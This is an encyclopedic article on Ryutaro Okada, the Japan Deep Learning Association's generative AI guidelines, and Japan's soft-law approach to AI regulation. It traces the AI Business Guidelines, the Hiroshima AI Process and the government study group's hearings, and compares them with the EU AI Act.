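# Ryutaro Okada and Japan's soft-law approach to AI regulation

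## Okada, his association and its 2023 guidelines for using generative AI

Ryutaro Okada (岡田隆太朗) is the managing director of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body for companies whose business depends on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI systems. In August 2024 he joined the AI Regime Study Group, a Cabinet Office panel that considered whether Japan needed AI legislation. In 2025 Japan passed the AI Promotion Act, which contains no penalties and leaves much of how companies should handle AI to guidelines. The JDLA had been writing guidelines since well before the law passed. In May 2023 it published a template that companies could copy to make their own rules for ChatGPT and similar tools, and many did.

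Okada's background is in starting companies and bringing people together. According to the biography in his 2024 talk *AI時代に求められる人材育成* ("Training people for the age of AI"), he started a company while a student at Keio University, sold it, founded several more, and co-founded the AI firm ABEJA in 2012. In 2015 he launched a project that used the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell* to get academics and companies working together. He also ran the secretariat of the Infinity Ventures Summit, a gathering of IT executives. He set up JDLA in 2017, served first as its secretary-general, and joined its board a year later. The biography lists no legal practice or academic research.

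### What JDLA is for

JDLA explained why it exists in *AIがもたらす社会と人材育成について* ("The society AI brings, and training people", 2018), slides for a meeting with a government minister. It said bluntly that Japan had lost on the internet and did not want to lose on deep learning. The founders also worried that "AI" had become a label for anything, and that bad work would drive good work from the market unless someone identified the good work. Their remedy was to certify people who had the skills, then build from training to industrial use, and then to national competitiveness.

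The association has grown since. The Cabinet Office's *構成員提出資料* (2024) ("Materials submitted by members") includes two slides that Okada submitted for the study group's first meeting. They list JDLA's membership as 45 regular members, 20 experts, 50 supporting members and 25 public bodies. At the end of 2018, it had 19 regular members, 12 experts and 15 supporting members. The regular members are companies with deep learning at the core of their business, and the public bodies are prefectures, cities and boards of education. JDLA's members are thus organisations and people who build, sell, study or buy AI. Its regular members are among the firms that would bear the cost of binding rules, though that does not make JDLA wrong about regulation.

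Okada was one of several links between JDLA and the government's advisers, and probably not the most important. JDLA's chair, the University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo, chaired both the government's AI Strategy Council and the study group Okada sat on. Arisa Ema, who led JDLA's public policy committee in 2018, was on the council, and Fumiko Kudo, whom JDLA listed among its expert members that year, was on the study group.

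Most people in Japan who have dealt with JDLA have done so through its exams. The G test ("G" for generalist) is for people who need to make business decisions about AI. Anyone can take it online at home. It has about 200 multiple-choice questions, lasts 120 minutes and costs 13,200 yen. The syllabus ranges from machine learning methods to copyright, data protection, bias and deepfakes. The E test, for engineers, is open only to those who have completed a JDLA-accredited course in the previous two years. JDLA said in 2018 that this was because a short exam cannot measure an engineer's ability in a field where models take so long to train. The first G test, in December 2017, had 1,448 candidates, of whom 823 passed. Okada's slides give cumulative totals of 124,167 candidates and 82,323 passes by June 2024.

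The association's work on rules also began before ChatGPT. In 2018 it made proposals while the economy ministry was drafting guidelines on contracts for AI and data, and then began work on a plain contract template that a young founder could use without much legal help. From 2020 a group under Ema studied AI governance, by which JDLA meant the ways many different actors manage and evaluate AI. Other groups produced a handbook on quality assurance in AI contracts and guidance on handling facial images as personal data. All of this is voluntary, and much of it is meant to be put to use right away.

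### Soft law, hard law and what lies between

*Soft law* means guidelines, principles and standards that state expected conduct but carry no legal penalty. *Hard law* means statutes and regulations that the state can enforce. Under *self-regulation*, companies or their associations set their own rules and apply them without the state. Under *co-regulation*, the state sets duties such as reporting, and companies work out the details.

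Four forms of regulation could address whether a bank tells customers that its website chatbot is an AI. Under hard law, a statute requires the notice and a regulator can fine the bank for leaving it out. Under soft law, a ministry recommends the notice in a guideline, and a bank that leaves it out breaks no law but may face public criticism. Japan's AI Business Guidelines are soft law. In this non-binding guidance, issued in April 2024, two ministries ask companies to tell the people concerned that AI is in use. Under self-regulation, an association of banks includes the notice in its own code and can at most withdraw a certificate or membership from a bank that doesn't comply. Under co-regulation, a statute requires the bank to inform its customers and report each year on how it does so, but the bank chooses the wording and placement of the notice.

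Soft law and self-regulation overlap, because soft law describes a rule's legal force and self-regulation describes who writes and applies it. JDLA's guidelines are both. The line between hard and soft law is also unclear. Inoue and Kamata (2025), in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, call the AI Promotion Act non-binding. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) ("Japan's AI legislation") classifies the same act as hard law, but notes that only one of its 28 articles really applies to companies and that none carries a penalty. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, uses the term "hybrid". The disagreement is mostly about whether a statute without penalties still counts as hard law.

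Atsushi Okada's *法制度の観点を中心とした論点整理ペーパー* (2023) ("Issues paper, mainly on the legal system") can be mistaken for Ryutaro Okada's work because it went to the government's AI Strategy Council on 26 May 2023 under the surname 岡田 alone. Atsushi Okada (岡田淳) is a lawyer at the firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. He argues that an either/or debate between hard and soft law is unproductive. In his view, the government should not rule out hard law, because well-designed hard law can protect individuals and make business more predictable, but in a fast-moving field regulation dates quickly and can hold back innovation. Atsushi is the only Okada on the council's membership list from that month, which Ryutaro reproduces in his 2024 slides. The Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) (minutes of the study group's third meeting) lists both men, Atsushi under the council and Ryutaro under the study group. JDLA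 has had another Okada on its board, Yosuke (岡田陽介), who chaired its group on personal data.

In his paper, the lawyer Atsushi Okada doubted that a duty to label content as "made with AI" would work, since such content is hard to detect and the duty might only drive it underground. This doubt has much less force for the bank's chatbot, because a regulator can check for the disclosure by opening the website. How well a disclosure rule works as hard law depends a great deal on whether anyone can detect a breach.

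### The 2023 template

JDLA published its generative AI usage guidelines (生成AIの利用ガイドライン) on 1 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Version 1.1 followed in October, according to *参考ガイドライン一覧*, an online list of Japanese AI guidance. The guidelines are for companies, local governments and other organisations whose staff use generative AI at work. They are not for firms that train models, unless those firms' staff also use chatbots.

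Okada's slides reproduce the preamble and the headings. The preamble describes the contents as the minimum that an organisation is advised to settle in its internal rules. To adapt the template, a company replaces the words in square brackets, such as its own name and that of the tool, and lists the AI services that staff may use. A note on the slide recommends building this list up as a whitelist. The company also spells out any uses it forbids, then checks the result against its existing data policies and adds or cuts as its business requires. The finished text is addressed to employees and explains that these tools save time and help with ideas but can also put the company in breach of the law or of someone's rights.

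Most of the text consists of cautions about what goes into the tool and what comes out. For data entered, the headings name six kinds of material that need care:

- works under copyright
- registered trademarks and designs
- the faces and names of well-known people
- personal information
- secrets that another company has shared under a duty of confidentiality
- the organisation's own secrets

The risk is clearest with other companies' secrets. An employee who pastes a client's document into a chatbot may be disclosing it to the company that runs the chatbot, which a confidentiality agreement with the client may forbid.

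The template contains five warnings about outputs. The content may be false, and using it may infringe someone's existing rights. Copyright may not protect the output, so a company could be unable to stop a competitor from copying its AI-made logo. Commercial use may not be allowed, and the provider's policies may impose further limits.

These are the concerns of a corporate legal department. No heading covers bias or telling customers that they are dealing with an AI, so a company that wants such rules has to add them. This focus seems reasonable for a first document written within months of ChatGPT's release, but it leaves out most of what people argue about in AI regulation.

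JDLA gives the guidelines away as a reference, asks companies for no commitment and imposes no consequences on those that ignore them. However, the data protection, copyright and contract law behind the headings binds companies whether or not they use the template. Part of what JDLA did was therefore to translate existing hard law into instructions that an office worker can follow. Once a company adopts the text as an internal rule, it can presumably enforce it against employees like any other.

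JDLA's stated purpose for the template was to help organisations introduce generative AI smoothly and to help its use spread through industry and society, as quoted in JUAS's *生成AIガイドラインに新解釈を加える* (2025) ("A new reading of the generative AI guidelines"), by a working group of the Japan Users Association of Information Systems. Okada said the guidelines were downloaded 50,000 times in the first month. JUAS reported in April 2025 that many companies were using them as a reference, and named Chiba Prefecture and Sophia University among the bodies that cite them in their own guidance. The downloads and citations are good evidence that the guidelines reached many organisations, but they are not evidence of compliance, because they don't show what employees paste into a chatbot.

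JUAS also thought the guidelines could be easier to use, and its members have reworked them twice. The second revision, JUAS's *生成AI活用ガイドライン* (2026) ("Guidelines for making use of generative AI"), is built around some twenty cases from different industries and gives the risks and recommended conduct for each. The group described the problem as too little use of AI, and cites a government survey in which 46.8% of Japanese companies used generative AI in their work, against 84.7% in the United States and 84.4% in China.

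JDLA has since moved into areas where mistakes have more serious consequences. In September 2025 it published guidance on contracts for developing generative AI, which a partner at the law firm Nishimura & Asahi helped to write, according to the firm's *Guidelines and Reference Materials on Contracts for Generative AI Development* (2025). A year later it launched a certificate for companies, the "C certification". An applicant must show that it knows which AI it uses, has a unit responsible for the risks, assesses those risks and acts on them. In Nikkei Business's *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート* ("AI governance certification starts"), a sponsored article, Matsuo explains that JDLA kept the list of requirements short so that companies of any size could take part. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 also requires internal audits and management reviews.

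The certificate adds an outside check, which the 2023 template lacked. It is still self-regulation, and the industry association that does the checking also approves the consultants who help applicants prepare.

### Literacy as the answer to risk

Okada's fullest statement on the subject is his Ehime talk of 18 July 2024, in which he urged people to use AI more. The slide title "not using it is the risk" (活用しないことがリスク) appears twice. He told the forum that AI was changing from the company's business into everyone's own business. He argued that organisations need literacy, governance and places to practise to make use of AI. According to the same slide, it is very important that everyone learns, rather than just one person.

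The talk addresses employees' fears about whether they may enter data, whether they may use the tool on their own initiative and whether its answers are right. The slides for this part, taken from JDLA's promotional material for the G test, describe these fears as vague anxieties caused by a lack of literacy. They recommend writing internal rules with the help of JDLA's guidelines, using the G test to teach staff how the technology works and what to watch for, and then starting to try it.

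JDLA held this view well before generative AI. It took part in the Digital Literacy Council, a public-private body formed in April 2021, and Matsuo was a member of the council. Koizumi (2021) presented the council to the economy ministry in *デジタルリテラシー協議会について* ("On the Digital Literacy Council"). JDLA also has a financial interest in this view, since it sells the exam it recommends.

The argument is still good for the risks in the template. An employee who leaks a client's file or forwards an invented figure has usually made a mistake, and training prevents mistakes. Training does much less about a company that understands the risk and takes it anyway, or a developer whose model is unsafe however carefully the customer uses it. People usually want hard law for those cases, and the Ehime slides contain no argument about them. Okada takes no position on regulation in the two slides he gave the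 study group a fortnight later, which describe JDLA's purpose, members and activities.

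## The Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Business Guidelines

In May 2023, the month JDLA published its template, Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima. The summit led to the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree on international rules for generative AI. By December the G7 governments had settled on principles and a code of conduct, all voluntary. The following April, two Japanese ministries built that text into the AI Business Guidelines, which are for every business that develops, supplies or uses AI. JDLA commented on the draft guidelines, and its comments are good evidence of what it wanted from soft law.

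### Eleven principles and a reporting framework

G7 ministers adopted an outline for the code of conduct in September 2023. Fumio Shimpo's *AI規正論* ("A theory of AI regulation", 2023) lists its ten points. Developers would take safety measures before release, look for weaknesses afterwards, publish what their models can and cannot do, guard against hackers and insiders, and help people recognise AI-made content, for example through watermarks. The final principles, dated 30 October 2023, closely follow these ten points and add an eleventh on controlling input data and protecting personal data and intellectual property.

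The code of conduct turns the eleven principles into actions for organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", meaning the most capable ones, including the latest general-purpose models and generative AI. In December the ministers extended the principles to everyone who works with advanced AI, where relevant to their role. They also added a twelfth principle, on responsible use, which encourages people to improve their own and others' digital literacy.

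None of this binds companies, because the G7 is a forum of governments that cannot legislate, and its statements are political commitments. A principle becomes enforceable only if a member country writes it into its own law. Shimpo notes that the September statement allowed for legal frameworks, voluntary commitments or a mixture of the two. The Hiroshima text therefore did not commit Japan to soft law at home.

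The last part was a reporting framework, which the G7 agreed in December 2024 and opened in February 2025. Organisations submit their own accounts of how they follow the code, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, publishes them. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese companies, according to the communications and economy ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026) ("AI Business Guidelines, version 1.2"). That is not many for a worldwide scheme, though few organisations build the most advanced systems.

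### How the guidelines work

The AI Business Guidelines replaced three earlier documents. The communications ministry had written one for AI developers in 2017 and one for users in 2019, and the economy ministry had written one on AI governance in 2021. A company that wanted to follow government advice had to read all three. The ministries merged them in April 2024, basing the new guidelines on the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.

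In the introduction, the ministries say they chose soft law because Japan's shrinking workforce means it needs AI, legislation lags behind the technology, and rules that spell out detailed duties could hold back innovation. They therefore set goals and let companies work out how to reach them. They also tell companies to match their precautions to the risk, meaning the severity and likelihood of harm.

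The guidelines sort businesses into three roles. An *AI developer* builds AI systems, an *AI provider* puts them into products or services for others, and an *AI user* uses them in its business. One company can have several roles. The guidelines don't cover private individuals who use AI outside work or anyone who only supplies data.

Ten common principles apply to all three roles. Each business is expected to carry out seven of them itself: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Businesses should pursue the other three (education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation) together with the rest of society. The ministries add specific duties for each role, coded with a letter for the role and the number of the principle. P-2, for example, marks a provider's duties on safety.

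The Hiroshima Process's international principles form a section of the guidelines' main text, and its code of conduct appears in the part for developers. According to the ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026) ("Overview of the AI Business Guidelines, version 1.2"), businesses involved with any AI system should act in line with the principles, while developers of advanced systems should also consult the code. The guidelines thus extend principles that the G7 wrote for the most powerful models to companies that may only use a chatbot.

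The main text of the AI Business Guidelines covers aims and expected conduct. A much longer appendix covers methods, with company examples, hypothetical cases, a checklist and a worksheet. Companies choose which methods to adopt.

### One bank's chatbot

Suppose the bank from the earlier example licenses a language model from a developer, and its IT department turns the model into a chatbot for the bank's website. The bank is then an AI provider, because it offers an AI service to outside customers. If its loan officers use the same model to summarise applications, the bank is an AI user as well. The customers have no duties under the guidelines.

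As a provider, the bank keeps to the uses the developer has set. It also checks whether its own conditions differ from those the developer expected, since a model tested on general questions may do badly on mortgage terms. The bank builds in privacy and security protections, tests the answers for bias and documents how the system works. Once the chatbot is running, the bank tells customers that they are dealing with an AI, warns them about entering personal information, and periodically checks that people are using it for its proper purpose.

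As a user, the bank makes sure that loan officers do not put personal or confidential data into the model inappropriately. If they use the model's output to assess an applicant, a person has to exercise reasonable judgement and the bank has to be able to account for the result. The bank should put most of its effort into the loans, because a mistaken summary could lead it to refuse someone a loan, while a mistake about opening hours causes a customer a wasted trip.

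The bank's management is responsible for the whole arrangement. It analyses the risks, sets goals, designs and runs a system to meet them, evaluates the results and repeats the process. The checklist and worksheet are tools for doing this.

The guidelines impose no penalty if the bank does none of this. The ministries warn only that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate. Data protection law still applies, but the bank's customers cannot easily find out whether it tested the chatbot for bias.

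### What JDLA asked the ministries to change

The ministries held a public consultation on the draft from 20 January to 19 February 2024. They received 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals, as they report in *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* (2024) ("Comments on the draft AI Business Guidelines, and our views on them"). Some individuals rejected generative AI outright or wanted the state to license its use. The ministries listed groups representing creators and broadcasters among the commenters behind a set of demands that included statutes instead of guidelines. They usually replied that they had noted the comment and would consider it in future revisions.

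JDLA was one of the 47, and the ministries' summary names it in ten entries. Two of these name only JDLA. The other eight merge comments from several bodies without showing who wrote which part.

In the first of its own two comments, JDLA said that some precautions in the common principles were too broad to carry out and that others suggested no concrete action. Its example was *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Under the draft, businesses were to take "necessary measures" against it. JDLA replied that much depends on the literacy of the person reading the output, and asked for "measures that can realistically be taken", such as warnings, in proportion to the risk. The ministries answered that companies could already take their own resources into account. Version 1.2 still has the words "necessary measures", with a footnote that gives training in AI's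 weaknesses as an example, which is close to JDLA's usual remedy.

The other comment JDLA submitted alone was about small developers. The draft appendix mentioned fail-safes, designs that keep a system safe when something goes wrong, as a way to handle unexpected conditions. JDLA said small firms would find these very hard to build and asked the ministries to list warning messages and shutting the system down as alternatives. The ministries noted the request.

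The joint entries contain more criticism of the same kind:

- The three roles did not match the international categories of developer, deployer and user, which could cause needless confusion.
- The text on transparency did not make clear who should tell what to whom.
- The advice on keeping logs was too vague to follow.
- There was far more about risk than about innovation, which had only three items.

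One joint entry lists JDLA with Google, two industry groups and individuals. The writer of one comment in it argued that the draft asked for the same precautions whatever the risk. The writer expected careful Japanese companies to hold back while their foreign rivals went ahead, because Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as binding in practice and foreign companies tend to see no obligation at all. JDLA probably wrote this comment, since it opens with the same phrase as the one JDLA made alone on the common principles, though the ministries do not say so. The writer proposed asking each company to do only what it considered necessary after identifying its risks, but the ministries did not change the text.

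Only one of the ten entries led to a change. JDLA and a Hokkaido AI firm, Chowa Giken, complained that developers would have to document everything they could, which would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. They wanted developers to choose what to record according to risk. The ministries added a footnote saying that documentation need not follow any set format, as long as the records are easy to check later. The footnote makes the work easier but does not reduce how much a company should record.

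Google, the electronics industry association JEITA and the business federation Keidanren had more success with their comments. The ministries then limited the duty to run a contact point for enquiries to what is "reasonable", so the bank in the example can now decide for itself how extensive a contact point its chatbot needs.

Despite its complaints, JDLA supported the overall approach. It was one of eleven bodies listed as supporting soft law, alongside technology companies and an association of consumer advisers. One of the comments in that entry was that the government should stay cautious about hard law in future, because it could discourage development in a fast-moving field.

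The ministries attribute all these comments to JDLA and name no individual. Ryutaro Okada was on JDLA's board at the time and may have approved them, but the comments record JDLA's position, not his. Neither the consultation record nor his 2024 slides for the study group contain a statement by him on the guidelines or the Hiroshima AI Process.

### Shimpo's case for standards backed by law

Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, argued against this whole approach in a 2023 article for the communications ministry's journal. The article was about the documents that the AI Business Guidelines later replaced. Since the new guidelines are no more binding, most of the argument still applies.

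In Shimpo's account, Japan had compromised between hard law and pure self-regulation by having government panels write guidelines. The economy ministry had admitted in 2021 that companies might have too little incentive to use non-binding guidelines. Yet the debate stalled, partly because people in Japan tended to equate regulation with prohibition. They warned about harm to innovations that did not exist, or blamed their own slowness on the lack of clear rules. Shimpo saw some benefit in avoiding legislation, because this had kept Japan in step with the United States, but pointed out that American senators were by then discussing licences for powerful AI.

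Shimpo's alternative borrows from product safety. In Japan, electrical goods carry a mark, called PSE, to show that they meet technical standards. Shimpo proposes something similar for AI:

1. Japan writes technical standards for AI systems, and a management standard for the companies that make or sell them.
2. A law requires developers, importers, sellers and service providers to meet the technical standards.
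3. Assessors check conformity, and the system carries a mark to prove it.
4. A new AI commission oversees the scheme.

Companies would still have some freedom in how they comply, so the scheme is closer to co-regulation than to a list of prohibitions. Shimpo modelled it on the EU's draft AI law but preferred Japanese standards to copies of European ones, while conceding that international work on standards was already well advanced. The bank could then look for a mark before licensing the model.

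Defenders of guidelines mainly argue that detailed rules date quickly and hold back innovation, which is the ministries' position, and that nobody yet knows how to do the checking. In the 2024 consultation, the software company Workday argued that the quality of audits would vary widely because there were no agreed technical standards for auditing AI or professional standards for auditors. Workday was objecting only to a suggestion of outside audits in the appendix, and its argument is stronger against a compulsory scheme. The argument has weakened a little now that JDLA itself certifies companies' AI governance. But JDLA's certificate covers how a company manages AI, while Shimpo's mark would have to show that a particular system is safe.

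The complaint about foreign competitors in JDLA's joint entry supports Shimpo's argument better than JDLA's own. If careful companies follow guidelines and others ignore them, soft law puts the careful ones at a disadvantage. A legal standard that every seller had to meet would remove that disadvantage if the government could enforce it abroad. JDLA and its co-signatories asked instead for less demanding guidelines for everyone.

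### How fast the guidelines change

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and have updated them about once a year, which is more often than most statutes change. Version 1.0 came out in April 2024, version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Two ministry panels prepare the revisions, and parliament does not have to vote on them.

Version 1.2 adds definitions of *AI agents* (systems that sense their surroundings and act with some autonomy towards a goal) and *physical AI* (AI that acts on the world through machines such as robots). The ministries also expanded the developer's role to include further training after a model is in use, and added references to the AI Promotion Act. They rewrote the section on the Hiroshima principles, which had been about advanced AI, to address everyone who works with AI.

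The guidelines now also include some of what commenters wanted in 2024. Publishers and lawyers fighting online piracy had asked the ministries to stop developers from training on pirated works. The ministries' pre-consultation draft, *AI事業者ガイドライン案* (2023), had no such provision, but version 1.2 contains a non-binding request that businesses take care to keep infringing copies out of training data.

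The guidelines cover agents less well. Companies had been selling agents for more than a year before the definition appeared, and the ministries' summary of each role's duties has no entry specific to them. If the bank replaced its chatbot with an agent that could move money between accounts, it would have to work out most of its precautions from the general principles on safety and human control.

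Fast revision also burdens the companies that follow the guidelines. Several commenters in 2024 asked the ministries to consult businesses before each update, and some wanted a fixed timetable. The ministries noted both requests but committed to neither.

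## Okada on the government study group, and the comparison with the EU AI Act

Even before the ministries issued the AI Business Guidelines in April 2024, people close to the government were asking whether guidelines would be enough. In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wrote *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"). They pointed out that the G7 had left each country to decide how to make its guidelines effective, and that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards binding rules for the most powerful models. Two of the five, Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, later joined the AI Regime Study Group. Another of the five was Atsushi Okada, the lawyer who shares Ryutaro Okada's surname.

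The agenda for the AI Strategy Council's ninth meeting, on 22 May, included a paper on the design of an AI regime, according to the minutes (Cabinet Office, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2024). The government set up the study group under the council in July. Public opinion was one reason to reconsider the soft-law approach. In a KPMG survey of 17 countries, 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share among the countries surveyed.

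Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended the first meeting on 2 August 2024 and set four principles for the discussion, which appear in the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) (minutes of that meeting):

1. Japan should respond to risk and promote innovation together, with guidelines as the base and measures in proportion to the risk.
2. The system should be flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and business.
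3. It should follow international guidelines and be able to work alongside other countries' rules.
4. The government should buy and use AI properly itself.

Kishida left open whether Japan needed a law. But the panel started from guidelines and was mostly deciding what to add to them, so a Japanese copy of the EU AI Act was never a likely result.

### Okada's seat

The Cabinet Office's list of the panel's fourteen members includes the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, academics, practising lawyers, and people from Fujitsu, the telecoms company NTT, the Software Association and the business federation Keidanren. One member came from an association of consumer advisers, and none from a body representing artists or authors. Matsuo chaired both the panel and JDLA, and in December the other members left it to him to make the final small corrections to the draft report.

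Okada attended the first meeting and the third to seventh. His attendance at the second, on 23 August 2024, is unconfirmed. In his two slides for the first meeting, he listed "standardisation activities" and hoped that people would use AI of their own accord, which is the closest the slides come to a position on regulation.

Other members used the same Cabinet Office meeting papers to argue a case. Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University contributed a page asking the panel to check whether existing law protected basic rights. Kudo suggested that any new statute could leave the details to ministerial orders and technical standards, as long as parliament still set the direction. Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, submitted an OECD principle that people should know when they are dealing with an AI and be able to challenge its results.

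The Cabinet Office published the members' spoken remarks without names, except for Matsuo's. Matching the other remarks to people by the order of speaking or by their employers' interests would be guesswork. Several members came from industry, and any of them could have asked for light regulation.

### What companies told the panel

Fifteen researchers, companies and other bodies spoke at three hearings in August and September. On 10 September the panel heard from two Japanese AI firms, ABEJA and Preferred Networks, which both wanted Japan to rely on existing law and soft law. Okada had co-founded ABEJA twelve years earlier, but a company lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, spoke for the firm, and nothing in the minutes connects Okada with what Furukawa said.

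Furukawa argued that nobody can judge an AI's risk without considering its use, so the government should regulate uses sector by sector and leave general-purpose technology alone. In Furukawa's view, existing laws already apply to AI, but ministries have not spelled out how, so people wrongly believe that Japan has no AI regulation. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Furukawa also had doubts about making developers disclose their safety tests, because they test in different ways on different data and nobody can compare the results. Furukawa added that small firms lack the big American companies' experience of *red teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

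Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks relied more on the market. Fujimura argued that bad AI should disappear without a law, because developers worry about their reputations and business customers avoid unethical products. Fujimura wanted legislation only where these pressures failed. Fujimura also said that starting with strict rules and relaxing them later would not work, because a country that fell behind could never catch up. When asked what existing law failed to cover, Fujimura could not think of a particular example.

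The market argument is reasonable for a firm selling to large companies that can inspect what they buy, but weaker when the people at risk are not the customers. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software cannot choose a different vendor, and may not even know that the employer used software.

Matsuo reported that some members had said at the first meeting that not everyone follows guidelines. One member had explained the AI Business Guidelines to foreign companies and found that they moved on to another topic once they heard there was no penalty. The same member said that the major companies followed soft law anyway and that Japan should use hard law sparingly. But the member saw a case for requiring developers to hand over information, and for rewarding conscientious firms with certificates or subsidies so that they did not lose out.

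Fujimura was pessimistic about foreign companies for a different reason. Rules for the most powerful models are largely about national security, and Fujimura did not expect foreign firms to give Japan security information even if a law required it. This is a serious problem for any Japanese statute, but it is a weak argument for guidelines, because a company that would defy a law is unlikely to volunteer the same information.

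After the hearing, a member suggested that the panel should also think of regulation as a way to protect companies. The panel also heard that some businesses feel safer with clear standards, while others see any standard as tighter regulation. Hironori Takamura, who works on international AI standards, told the panel that companies exist to make a profit but will obey a law if there is one. Takamura thought Japan should link laws with standards if this would make its companies more competitive.

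Two days later the panel heard from larger companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) (minutes of the fourth meeting). Google wanted to start from existing law and fill only the gaps. Meta argued that developers of open models should not be held responsible for damage caused by companies that misuse them. NTT proposed starting with soft law, collecting cases of harm, and then writing hard law where the cases showed a need.

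Microsoft asked for more legal regulation than the two Japanese AI firms did. It proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government, and licensing infrastructure providers so that these providers could check that developers had done so. Large companies can more easily afford to comply with such rules than start-ups can, which may explain part of the difference.

NTT's plan depends on someone finding the harm. Members said that collecting cases was the hardest part, and one said that the panel had been hearing about responsible uses of AI and should also look for damage from irresponsible uses. This is a fair criticism of the hearings as evidence, because companies that accept an invitation to explain their AI governance to the Cabinet Office are probably better behaved than most. Another member said that soft law alone was not effective enough and that ministries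 had to monitor companies and change the rules where necessary.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act sorts systems into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk, as the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *EU 人工知能法（AI Act）* (2024) explains. It bans systems that threaten people's safety or fundamental rights. It requires an assessment of a high-risk system's effects and its conformity with the rules before the system goes on the market. Under the deal that EU negotiators reached in December 2023, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, depending on the violation.

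The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because one model can end up in thousands of products. Providers must write technical documentation and disclose information about training data. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also evaluate them and report incidents. The Act presumes such risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model.

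The panel heard arguments for and against this threshold. Fujimura objected that data quality increasingly matters more than model size. Microsoft accepted that computation might become a worse measure, but defended it because data-centre operators can see when a customer exceeds the threshold, and because the EU and the United States both used it. The second reason soon weakened, because the US order, which had a similar threshold of 10^26 operations, lasted only until 20 January 2025.

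Much of the technical detail sits outside the Act, in *harmonised standards*. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and companies choose the ones that fit their products. Takamura told the panel that Japan had guidelines and took part in international standards work, but had not connected its laws to the standards.

This arrangement partly addresses the complaint that statutes date too quickly, since engineers can revise a standard without reopening the Act. It also bears on Furukawa's objection that nobody has agreed how to test AI, because a legal duty gives people a reason to agree on a test. But if the duty begins before the standard is ready, companies have to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and a wrong guess would hurt small companies most.

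Some Japanese companies are still subject to the EU AI Act, even though Japan has chosen soft law. At the study group's fifth meeting, on 26 December 2024, members said that companies were following the EU rules because they were the strictest, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). One member added that Japanese companies were taking little part in drafting the detailed guidance under the Act.

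The University of Tokyo ran a series of online seminars on this problem. JDLA supported the session on 12 May 2025, along with Japan's AI Safety Institute and a research centre at Osaka University, according to Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect* (2025). The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules to companies elsewhere. Tokyo College reports that JDLA also supported the next session, in July, on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. An association can help its members comply with a law without endorsing it, and JDLA's support for the seminars is not a statement by Okada. His slides and the panel's minutes contain no statement attributed to him on the EU AI Act.

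### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer with shops in Paris and Osaka buys software that ranks job applicants. For the Paris shop, the software is high-risk because the EU puts AI for employment in that tier. Someone has to assess it before it goes on the market, though the EU has since postponed these duties. The rules are stricter if the software also claims to read applicants' emotions from their faces, because the EU bans emotion recognition in workplaces in principle. A member noted this ban at the study group's sixth meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

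In Osaka, the retailer could start using the software without any such assessment under the rules the panel was reviewing. The AI Business Guidelines recommend that it watch for bias and keep a person involved in the decision. The panel's interim report lists the laws that might apply if the software treats people unfairly, including labour law, the Civil Code, data protection law and the statute on disability discrimination. These laws are binding, so Japan does not leave hiring software to soft law alone. But much of its protection depends on someone noticing a problem after the software is in use, whereas the EU requires checks beforehand.

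Rejected applicants would have difficulty noticing this because they rarely see how the software ranked them or anyone else. In a footnote on the risks of relying on AI, the panel cited a school district in Houston that used a statistical model of teachers' performance from 2007 to 2016 to dismiss teachers or refuse to renew their contracts. Many of the teachers, who at least knew about the model, went to court to stop its use.

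The member who described the EU ban also said that Japanese recruiters did not appear to follow the OECD principle on explaining and challenging AI decisions, which Japan had promoted. The member proposed that ministries first check whether companies using AI were obeying existing law, enforce it where they were not, and legislate or issue guidelines if they found gaps. The member did not call for a Japanese version of the EU AI Act.

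Lending is a better case for Japan's approach than hiring. The EU also treats AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, argued in the public consultation that Japan already regulates this field through its laws on moneylending and instalment sales, so a new AI law should leave it out. Lenders have a regulator that knows their business and can ask to see how they make decisions. The broad laws on the panel's list for hiring provide less of this oversight, so the case for checking hiring software in advance is stronger.

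At the same December meeting, one member praised the draft report as a "Japanese model" that could attract AI companies and differed from the EU's comprehensive regulation. Another thought the contrast between a hard-law Europe and a soft-law America was out of date. Matsuo also rejected a simple choice between hard and soft law, and suggested that Japan's system might be the most advanced in the world, although the system did not yet exist.

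### The interim report

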